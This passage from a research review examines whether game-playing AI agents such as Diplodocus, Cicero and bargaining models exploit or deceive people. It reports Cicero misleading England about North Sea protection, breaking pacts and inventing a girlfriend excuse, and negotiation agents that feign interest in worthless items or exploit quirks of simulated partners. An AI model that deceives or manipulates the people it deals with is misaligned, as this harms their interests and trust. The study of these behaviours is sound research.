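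The λ given to other players limits how far this goes. Under the piKL formula, an enemy with λ = 1 who kept losing in the south would guard it about 65% of the time, so always attacking there would no longer be worthwhile. BRBot does not account for such reactions. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that Diplodocus improves on BRBot because people are less likely than the imitation policy to make very bad moves.

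### The tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with BRBot and DORA, in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High trained with simulated players that stayed closer to human play, on average, than the ones Diplodocus-Low trained with. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid people by the hour, not by results, to discourage them from colluding. They also tested each agent in 1,000 games against a mix of programs, most of them based on human data.

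| Player | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 2 | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% |

The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games and corrects for the strength of the opponents and the country each player controlled. The margins are one standard error. Each agent played only 50 games with people, and the company running the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

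The tournament supports the claim that self-play alone isn't enough. Diplodocus-High scored 14 percentage points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. DORA had beaten top players at the two-player version, but was about average among these people. The four-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be due to luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the results also don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is much clearer in the games against programs, but those programs may share more of Diplodocus's assumptions than people do.

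### Exploitation or coordination

Diplodocus-High scored about twice as much as DORA against the same pool of people. If DORA counts as equilibrium play, this looks like targeted exploitation, but the definition requires an agent to profit from people's mistakes, and many of the habits that Diplodocus fits its play to aren't mistakes. For example, an ally who expects to meet in the north isn't making a mistake by going there.

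DORA is also a questionable baseline, since it plays an equilibrium that people don't use. SearchBot computes an equilibrium among orders that people are likely to give, and its 26.6% on webDiplomacy is almost the same as Diplodocus's score. The comparison is rough because the players and scoring rules differed, but it suggests that much of DORA's disadvantage came from not knowing human conventions rather than from failing to exploit human errors.

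Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by the four agents without knowing which agent had played them. Each said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two versions of Diplodocus. They found DORA bad at cooperating, and two noted that it started fights it couldn't win or attacked too many players at once. But they disagreed about much else. One thought Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate and took advantage of other players' mistakes, while another called its cooperation good. Their ratings of Diplodocus-Low's strength ranged from "exceptional" to "very weak".

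Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes clearer cases of exploitation in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Zijlstra helped develop Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy with talk and uses the same planning method as Diplodocus. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and gave supports that had no tactical use but seemed to signal friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly open, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

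Diplodocus may not have planned this betrayal, although it looks planned. One of the three reviewers noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, so it could have signalled friendship when that looked useful and separately decided to attack when Austria became vulnerable. Whether or not it planned the betrayal, it profited from Zijlstra's trust.

Diplodocus also often played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a large fleet. This left its western border open to attack by France, but according to Zijlstra, most people playing France didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German fleet. Diplodocus was relying on this predictable reaction. Whether it exploited France depends on how France did afterwards, since peace on that border may have helped both players.

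The scores of the other players could help answer this. When Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, the six people in its games averaged about 12%, roughly two points below break-even. So its gains came from people, but the averages don't show which ones. Researchers could compare people who supported Diplodocus's units with people in similar positions who didn't. If the supporters scored higher, Diplodocus was coordinating with them at the expense of others, and if they scored lower, it was exploiting their trust.

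Repeated games with a recognisable agent would be another test, because people should become less willing to trust an agent that betrays them and should stay allied with one that coordinates well. The tournament couldn't show this because all players were anonymous. Zijlstra learned from playing Diplodocus, but mainly by copying some of its ideas, such as seizing easily defended areas when under attack instead of protecting home centres.

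Exploitation is impossible in the card game Hanabi, where all players share one score. Hu, Wu and colleagues adapted piKL to this game in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). Their agent did better than human experts when teamed with a varied group of people. It also outperformed a plain best response to an imitation policy in repeated games with experts. Fitting an agent to human habits can therefore improve coordination by itself.

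The two-player version of Diplomacy would be the opposite test, because France and Austria have nobody to ally with. An agent anchored to human play would show targeted exploitation there if it scored higher than the 78% DORA scored against the same top players.

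## Diplomacy with talk: whether Cicero exploited people through language

In standard Diplomacy, players send each other private messages before every turn. They propose alliances, ask for support and make promises, which the rules don't require them to keep. An agent that can write might therefore persuade people to make mistakes, as well as profit from the ones they would make anyway.

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, was the first program to play this version at a strong human level. Its developers said it was mostly honest, but critics have called it an expert liar.

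### How Cicero plans and writes

Cicero combines a language model with a planner that uses piKL to keep its predictions close to human play. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. The planner controls what the language model writes about through an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. During negotiations, Cicero goes through these steps:

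1. **Predict.** A human-imitation policy predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations so far.
2. **Plan.** piKL adjusts these predictions, and Cicero then looks for the orders that do best against them.
3. **Choose an intent.** Cicero's half of the intent is the orders it currently plans to give. For the other half, it considers orders the recipient might plausibly give and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
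4. **Write.** The language model drafts messages that fit the intent. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might ask for support there.
5. **Filter.** Further models reject drafts that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its most recently planned orders.

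The planning step protects Cicero from a simple trick that works on a policy that only imitates people. In one example, an imitation policy playing England was 94% likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the policy became 85% likely to send it there. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that people usually write such messages only after a real agreement, so the policy treated the thanks as evidence of one.

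The developers also tried to make Cicero's messages match its plans. They labelled each message in the training data with the orders it implied, using a model trained on turns when players seemed to have told the truth. Diplomacy experts later judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 test situations to be consistent with its plan.

But Cicero has little reason to stick to a plan it has announced. It chooses the orders *a* that maximise

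$$u(a)+0.003\,\ln\tau(a)$$

where *u*(*a*) is its expected share of the points and τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation policy gives those orders after reading the conversation. Suppose Cicero's promises make one set of orders ten times less likely than another. Cicero will still prefer it if it raises the expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't consider how its messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

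One of the filters comes closest to exploiting people through language. For each of eight drafts, Cicero predicts how the recipient would react and how well its own planned orders would then do. If the drafts differ enough, it rejects the worst three. The developers wanted to stop Cicero from warning its victims, but the same filter would favour a message that reassures a victim over one that alarms them.

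### Forty games in an anonymous league

Between August and October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiations. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double its 82 opponents' average of 12.4%. It finished second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Nobody told the players that one of their opponents was a program. Brown and colleagues expected people to treat an agent differently if they knew it was one, because in earlier games without talk, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

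SearchBot and Diplodocus-High had scored 26.6% and 27% against people without sending messages. Their opponents and time limits differed from Cicero's, and the people in Cicero's games could use language too, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much talk helped Cicero. But the scores do show that an agent can do this well against people through moves alone.

Talk helped Cicero coordinate. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. This happened 2.6 times a game between Cicero and other players, and would have happened 2.1 times if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before anyone spoke. The human players did this 3.5 times a game.

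Bakhtin and colleagues write that they achieved this result by making Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other players.

### The charge of premeditated deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined transcripts from the experiment and concluded that Cicero had planned some of its lies in advance. In the main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

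In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England together. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

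Meta could reply that Cicero isn't lying if it changes its plan only after making a promise. Cicero may have meant to respect the troop-free zone when it agreed to it, then found a better option when it recalculated. Park and colleagues argue that this can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. For a change of plan to explain the reassurance, Cicero would have had to switch from attack to defence and back again.

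Cicero could also mislead players without changing its plan. It plans only the current turn. For later turns, its intents come from a model that predicts what people would do, so a promise to help if somebody invades later may not reflect any plan. The language model also sometimes writes messages that contradict the intent it was given, and in one test the filter for such messages caught only 65% of them. During the league, a separate computer handled the conversation with each player, so a message to England could rest on slightly outdated information about what Cicero and Germany had just agreed. The girlfriend story probably came from imitation too, since players in the training data often wrote about their lives. The developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions.

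The transcripts and orders show that Cicero gave England a false impression while preparing an attack with Germany. They don't show which orders Cicero was planning when it made the promise. Researchers would need to know the intent behind that message to distinguish a deliberate lie from an abandoned plan or an empty phrase.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, which doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs or intentions. Under this definition, it matters how often Cicero misled people, and a few selected examples can't show that. In a 2024 statement to the news agency AFP, reported by SpaceDaily, Meta didn't contest the charge of deception but described Cicero as "purely a research project".

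### Measuring promises and persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games to measure how Cicero and people communicate. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero played the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The people came from Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 a game and knew that a computer was playing.

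Before negotiating, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents for comparison. People also marked the messages they sent and received as true or as lies. Together, the players exchanged 27,665 messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues used four measures:

- **Broken commitment.** A player promises or agrees to give an order, then doesn't give it. This includes honest changes of plan.
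- **Successful persuasion.** A player suggests an order that the recipient hadn't planned, and the recipient then gives it.
- **Perceived lie.** A person marks a message they received as a lie.
- **Admitted lie.** A person marks their own message as a lie.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken commitments, share of messages | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
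| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Perceived lies, share of messages | 14.4% | 7.1% | – |
| Admitted lies, share of messages | – | 2.0% | 5.3% |

(The last row divides the lies by the messages people sent to that kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by all the messages people sent, which gives 0.6% and 3.7%.)

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Cicero also did better than people with each of the seven powers. Averaged across the powers, it finished with 6.0 supply centres, compared with 3.3 for people. Having several Ciceros in the same game may also have helped it, since they shared the same habits.

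By these measures, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used software to translate messages into moves and detect broken commitments. In a check of about 4,800 messages, experts agreed with 51% of the cases the software flagged (its precision), and it found 71% of the cases the experts identified (its recall). The persuasion detector was better, with a precision of 81% and a recall of 72%.

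Roughly half of the 53 broken commitments from Cicero to people that the software found could therefore be false alarms. The software also missed broken promises of alliance and classified at least one conditional promise as firm, and Cicero's promise to defend England was conditional.

Counting broken commitments per message also favours Cicero, because it sent more messages than people did. Each Cicero broke roughly 0.2 commitments a game to each person at the table, while each person broke about 0.25 to each other person. So Cicero wasn't unusually treacherous by the standards of Diplomacy, but the gap between it and people is smaller than it looks from the percentages.

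People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were mostly wrong. In a sample of 289 messages that people had marked as lies, experts agreed that only 5 were lies. Players had become good at recognising Cicero by the end of a game, which may have made them more suspicious. They lied to it more often than to each other, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. This fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people lack guilt towards AI agents.

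The persuasion rates are the best direct evidence that Cicero was worse than people at influencing others with words. But they only count cases in which someone changed their orders. If Cicero reassured England and England then left its coast open as it had already planned, that wouldn't count as persuasion, even though Cicero's reassurance is supposed to have worked this way in the North Sea case. The rates also don't show whether the people Cicero persuaded lost anything by following its advice.

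### What happens when the messages change

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needs meaningful messages to win. They ran 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In a third of the games, these three wrote normally, and in another third, only their messages about game actions were delivered. In the rest, each message was a random one from an earlier game, sent by the same country to the same recipient in the same game year.

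The copies of Cicero that could discuss only game actions did best, but they finished just 0.2 supply centres ahead of those that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's messages therefore made almost no difference to its results against other Ciceros.

However, other Ciceros are hard to influence through talk. Brown and colleagues had earlier tested one Cicero against six agents that imitated people, and talk made a very large difference in those games.

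| Version of Cicero | Average score against six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
| Normal | 32.0% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| Sends more messages, without intents or filters | 52.0% |

Cicero did just as well when its messages no longer depended on its plans, so it was gaining from the number of messages rather than their content. In games between people, players who exchange many friendly messages usually also act friendly. The imitation agents had learned this pattern, so any player could make them friendlier by sending many messages. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which could be chance.

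Here an agent exploited a weakness in simulated people that real people may not share. Cicero used the more talkative setting in the league, where nobody compared it with a quieter one. Real people might like a player who writes often, but they are also more likely than simulated people to notice when the messages make little sense.

### Language models in talking games since Cicero

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested such models in games against each other. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to defend someone or stay neutral. These rates are per promise and Cicero's are per message, so they aren't comparable. The researchers left games with people to future work.

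*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines language-model agents in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors have to talk to avoid suspicion. It cites earlier studies in which reasoning models were often better at deceiving others than at detecting deception. An agent that deceives other models may therefore be succeeding against unusually gullible opponents.

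*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied deception between human players. Its method works out what deal a message proposes, then uses a Diplomacy agent's estimates to calculate the rewards and check whether the offer is too good to be true. The method detected human deception with high precision, whereas a language model flagged many true messages as deceptive. The paper suggests using such methods to make people stop and question suspicious offers. The ability to judge positions, which helps Cicero choose its moves, could also help protect people from deception.

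### Moves or words

Cicero seems to have won mostly through its moves. It persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded each other, yet it beat them whichever power it played. Jonathan May, who worked on the 2024 study, also attributes Cicero's success to having seen a great deal of Diplomacy and knowing which moves to make. In the same interview with Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, he calls its writing "garbage". That seems too harsh a description of its messages, since Cicero rarely broke specific commitments and experts often found them consistent with its plans.

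Language probably still mattered in two ways. A player who ignores everyone is unlikely to find allies, so Cicero may have had to write reasonably well for its moves to succeed. Cicero also used people's messages to predict their orders, which could let it exploit them without persuading them of anything. For example, it could attack a province whose owner had just mentioned moving an army away.

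A direct test would have Cicero play against similar groups of people, sending some groups its normal messages, some simplified messages and others none. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games in which Cicero could communicate only its intended moves. A sample that small could reveal a very large effect of language, but not a modest one.

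## Negotiating agents trained by self-play and tested on people

Cicero could win with mediocre messages because it chose good moves. A negotiating agent depends more on what it says, because it earns nothing unless the other side agrees to a deal. An agent that learns to push hard against training partners that give in easily may therefore earn less when it negotiates with people.

### Books, hats and balls

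*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a bargaining game that many later studies have used. Two players divide a collection of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole collection. The players exchange messages, then each separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. If the records don't match, or the players give up, both score zero.

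In one negotiation, a person and an agent divided three books, three hats and a ball. The person valued each book at 2 points and everything else at 1. The agent valued each hat at 2 and everything else at 1. The person took the books and scored 6, and the agent took the rest and scored 7. If the person had instead taken two books, a hat and the ball, the person would still have scored 6, but the agent would have scored only 5. As with the spare lock in the bicycle sale, trading items that the players value differently adds points without lowering either player's score.

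A player who cared only about points would accept any deal worth more than zero, even if the other side took nearly everything. An agent can exploit such a player easily, but many people would rather have no deal than one that unequal.

### Training against an imitation of people

Lewis and colleagues built their agents in three steps:

1. **Imitate.** A neural network learned to predict the messages and final divisions in 5,808 negotiations between online workers.
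2. **Reinforce.** A copy of this network negotiated with the original. Training made its messages more likely after an above-average score and less likely after a below-average one.
3. **Plan.** Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages and simulates five continuations of the conversation for each. It sends the message with the highest average score.

The researchers call the second step self-play, but only one copy of the network learned. They kept the original frozen because the language drifted away from English when both copies learned. The training therefore resembles the Go researchers' attack on a frozen KataGo, except that the frozen opponent here was trained to imitate people.

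The table gives average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The people believed that they were negotiating with another person.

| Agent | Agent's and partner's scores, imitation model as partner | Agreement | Agent's and person's scores | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 77% |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 and 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67% |
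| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 93% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72% |
| Reinforcement and planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57% |

The agent with both reinforcement learning and planning earned 2.9 points more than the imitation-only agent against the imitation model, but no more against people. It averaged 8.0 points when people agreed to a deal. If they had agreed as often as they did with the imitation-only agent, it would have averaged about 6.1 points overall instead of 4.6. Its human partners averaged 1.6 points less than the imitation-only agent's partners, so its toughness lowered people's scores without raising its own.

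In negotiations with people, reinforcement learning improved on imitation in the deals people accepted, but not in the overall averages. Lewis and colleagues describe this result as an improvement on imitation.

The agents had learned habits that worked on the simulated partner, a model that imitated people. They often repeated the same demand in different words, which was more effective against this model than against people. They also began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. The simulated partner tended to accept these counter-offers because such openings usually came just before the end of the human dialogues.

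The payment terms may have made people more willing to walk away than they would normally be. The workers who supplied the dialogues received a fixed sum, plus a bonus only for a perfect score. If the same terms applied in the test, a person who accepted a deal worth four points earned no more than one who walked away.

### Feigned interest

In one game, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. The person refused. The agent then gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring 10 to the person's 6.

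Lewis and colleagues report many cases like this and say their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. Planning favours any message that tends to lead to high scores in simulation, so the agent can deceive without a theory of the other person's beliefs.

The study doesn't show that the tactic helped against people, because nobody compared negotiations in which the agent feigned interest with similar ones in which it didn't. In this example, the person might have accepted the same division if the agent had simply asked for the hats. Or they might have held out for one hat, making the scores 5 for the agent and 8 for the person.

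### Practising with a partner that refuses

About 80% of the human dialogues ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them rarely refuses a bad deal. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the imitation model accepted items worth nothing to it while the trained agent took 8 points. The researchers tested whether a tougher practice partner would help.

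About 100 people negotiated with each of six trained agents. Three agents maximised their own points. The other three had a "fair" reward, equal to their own points minus 0.75 times the difference between the two scores. An 8–4 split in its favour was therefore worth 5 to a fair agent, while a 6–6 split was worth 6.

| Agent's goal | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
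| Own points | Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24% |
| Own points | Frozen copy of the agent in the first row | 5.9 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Fairness | Imitation model | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5% |

(The other two fair agents had similar results.)

The agent in the third row was as selfish as the first, but it learned to make concessions because its practice partner wouldn't give in and both scored zero if they hadn't agreed after 20 messages. People who negotiated with it scored 1.5 points more than those who faced the first agent, and half as many negotiations failed. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so this agent appears to have helped people without lowering its own score.

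### Self-play without human dialogues

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the same task to study how much the players' goals affect self-play. If a player's items are worth *X* to them and the partner's items are worth *Y* to the partner, the player's reward is

$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

With λ = 0, each player wants only their own points, as in the original game. With λ = 1, both want the highest total, so their interests coincide. With λ = −1, each wants to beat the other, so the game is zero-sum.

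The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which received the rules but no example dialogues. In each round of training, two copies played 500 games. The researchers kept each player's side of a game if that side scored above average, then trained the model to produce more dialogues like the ones they kept. They repeated this up to ten times, with both copies using the updated model.

They collected 1,175 games with people, who earned 20 cents a point in the original game and 10 cents a point in the cooperative one. (Cooperative scores are totals for both players.)

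| Version | Score in self-play | Score with people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |

The skill transferred to people, but it was mostly the ability to complete the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items, broke the format or recorded a division that contradicted the conversation. Training nearly eliminated formatting errors and, in the original game, reduced the share of messages that were false, impossible or inconsistent from 27% to 6%. That measure includes lies about a player's values, so this training didn't encourage the kind of deception that Lewis and colleagues described.

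Liao and colleagues tested whether the model had also become a better bargainer. In the original game, later versions scored higher with people, with a correlation of 0.29 between training rounds and score. The correlation fell to −0.04 when the researchers excluded games without a deal, so the later versions were reaching more deals but not better ones. Only 49% of all games with people ended in a deal where neither player's score could be raised without lowering the other's.

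The filter helps explain this. At the start, fewer than 7% of self-play games ended in agreement and the average score was 0.4, so almost any deal scored above average. The first rounds therefore mainly rewarded agreement. Since both players score zero without a deal, the people negotiating with the agents must have gained from this too.

GPT-3.5 had learned from a vast amount of human writing before it began self-play, unlike DORA, the Diplomacy agent that also trained by self-play without human games. Liao and colleagues suggest that this earlier training may keep a model from drifting away from human behavior, and that ten rounds of self-play may also be too few for it to drift far.

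Even so, scores with people in the cooperative game began to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment on the original game, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on dialogues written by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds of self-play, then fell to 3.6 after the third. Its self-play score only went from 5.8 to 5.6, so it barely reflected the drop with people.

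### The zero-sum version

With λ = −1, the model got better at reaching agreement with itself but not with GPT-4, and about 95% of games failed in a preliminary test with people.

The cause was that the model had learned a private convention of recording the items its partner should get instead of its own. Suppose two copies agree to split three books, with two for the first and one for the second. The first records one and the second records two, so the total is correct. If a person takes the second copy's place, the person and the model each record one book, and the deal fails because the records don't add up to three.

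This result is surprising because self-play has its best guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, but this version of the game is a poor test of them. Either player can secure a score of zero by refusing every deal, and any deal that gives one player more than zero gives the other less than zero, so two careful players have nothing to gain from talking. Few games produced a useful training signal, and the model learned from deals it had reached by accident. The failure shows that self-play can settle on a convention that people don't share, but it is weak evidence about whether zero-sum training produces agents that exploit people.

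### Agents built around human bargainers

Another line of research began with how people negotiate. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes an early agent that played an equilibrium strategy in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The agent kept proposing the same agreement, which frustrated people, and the talks often ended without a deal.

The ultimatum game shows why equilibrium play can do so badly. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so at equilibrium the proposer offers almost nothing and the other player accepts. If people accept an offer of *x* out of 100 with probability *p*(*x*), the proposer actually earns

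$$(100-x)\,p(x)$$

on average. Say people accept an offer of 1 only 10% of the time, an offer of 40 90% of the time and an offer of 50 always. These offers then earn the proposer 9.9, 54 and 50, so the best response to people is to offer 40. It earns far more than equilibrium play and is also far more generous.

In *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus describe an agent that learns such offers by playing one person after another. When someone accepts an offer, the agent assumes that they would also have accepted a higher one, and it offers the next person less. After a rejection, it offers more. The agent earned more than people in the same role earned on average. All the agents that Lin and Kraus reviewed had been tested on people, and none used an equilibrium strategy.

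In negotiations over several issues, people differ more and an agent may meet each person only once. *Facing the challenge of human-agent negotiations via effective general opponent modeling* (Oshrat, Lin and Kraus, 2009) introduced KBAgent, which uses a database of other people's past negotiations to estimate which offers a new person will accept. Kraus reports that it scored significantly higher than its human partners in both roles of two scenarios, a job interview and talks on a tobacco treaty. An earlier agent without the database did so in only one role of each scenario.

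A later agent, NegoChat, came closer to exploiting people. KBAgent proposed complete packages, but people who negotiate by chat tend to settle one issue at a time. NegoChat adapted to this habit and reached better deals for itself in less time. People scored lower against it than against KBAgent, and Kraus concludes that NegoChat achieved some of its success by leaving people with worse deals.

Another agent, SIGAL, used machine learning to predict people's offers and reactions in a game where players could reveal private information before bargaining. It outscored people and equilibrium agents in a study with hundreds of participants. The equilibrium agents made very selfish final offers, which people mostly rejected, while SIGAL learned to make offers that benefited people without lowering its own score. Its training carried over to similar games, but a completely new setting required new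 human data.

Such agents have also competed in an annual negotiation contest. Baarslag, Aydoğan, Jonker and other researchers report that in its first Human-Agent League, the agents' varied strategies led to different outcomes on many measures.

Adapting to each person seems to help an agent less than having a general model of people. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) compared an agent that kept adjusting its reading of each person's emotions with a generic version. Across 66 participants, personalisation raised the agent's score from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. People conceded more to the personalised agent, but their scores didn't change significantly.

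An agent can also model its opponents without any human data. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained a growing pool of agents for Deal or No Deal, each a best response to a mixture of earlier ones. During play, the agent estimates which members of the pool its opponent resembles and responds to them. The best agents achieved about the same combined score with people as people did with each other. They also matched people on the product of the two players' scores, which is higher when the same total is split more evenly (25 for a 5–5 split, 16 for 8–2). Neither measure shows whether the agents took advantage of anyone.

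### Language models trained to bargain

Since 2025, researchers have trained much stronger language-model negotiators, but their main results come from matches with other models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a mid-sized model whose gains from its deals were more than double those of much larger models. The model also held up against stronger opponents it hadn't met in training and against simulated hostile personalities.

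Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model separately on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal. In one price negotiation, the buyer's score is the share it captures of the gap between the two sides' limits. Training raised this score from 0.17 to 0.84. In the bicycle sale, where the limits were 60 and 100 dollars, that is like the buyer paying 66 dollars instead of 93, with the seller losing the 27 dollars the buyer saves.

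Hua and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other five tasks. Training on one kind of price haggling raised the score in this negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on Deal or No Deal lowered it to 0.15. Training on scheduling meetings lowered the score in the other haggling task from 0.32 to 0.17. If changing the task can remove so much of the benefit of training, replacing simulated sellers with real ones might too.

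Other researchers use self-play in zero-sum language games to improve models' general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) found that this works, while training against a fixed opponent fails because the model overfits to that opponent's strategy. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play still teaches tricks specific to each game, and it rewards games in which the model's reasoning looks more widely useful. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games. Better reasoning might help a model bargain with people, but it wouldn't be enough to predict which offers they reject out of anger.

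## General-purpose language models bargaining with people

Chatbots such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 can bargain without training in the specific game, because the human writing they learned from includes plenty about haggling. Tests of these models show how much bargaining skill comes with general training, but only some have people bargain against models. In the others, people bargained with people and models with models, so those tests can't show whether a person or a model would take advantage of the other.

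### Trading chips in separate groups

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and models in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both can gain by swapping blue for green. The players take turns proposing trades and can't talk. The 216 human participants played only with each other, in groups of three. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro or a Bayesian program written for the game.

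The Bayesian program starts by treating all private values in the range as equally likely, then rules out those that conflict with how the other players respond to offers. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming the others accept any profitable trade. Suppose it values blue chips at 80 cents each and offers four green chips for five blue ones. Another player will accept if a blue chip is worth less than 40 cents to them.

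| Green chips offered for five blue | Program's gain if someone accepts | Chance that at least one player accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.50 | 40% | $0.99 |
| 4 | $2.00 | 56% | $1.11 |
| 5 | $1.50 | 69% | $1.04 |

The program therefore offers four. If both players refuse, it infers that blue chips are worth at least 40 cents to each of them, and its best offer rises to six.

Groups of Bayesian programs achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%.

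GPT-4o and people reached these similar totals with different offers. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often gave more chips than it asked for, and some of its offers would have lost it money. Other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of them. This generosity needn't lower the group's total, because another copy receives whatever one gives away, but a person playing against GPT-4o could have kept what it gave away.

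The Bayesian program's high score doesn't show that it would exploit people either. It played only with copies of itself, which accept any profitable trade, whereas people may turn down a lopsided one. Qian and colleagues say they have no reason to believe its behaviour would work in real negotiations.

### Small models selling a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also compared people and models without having them bargain with each other. It used a house sale in which the seller can't accept less than $225,000, the buyer can't pay more than $235,000, and neither knows the other's limit. The human negotiations came from an earlier dataset. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with a copy of itself 100 times.

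To describe how each side made concessions, the researchers fitted a curve to its offers:

$$y=d+b\tanh(ax-c)$$

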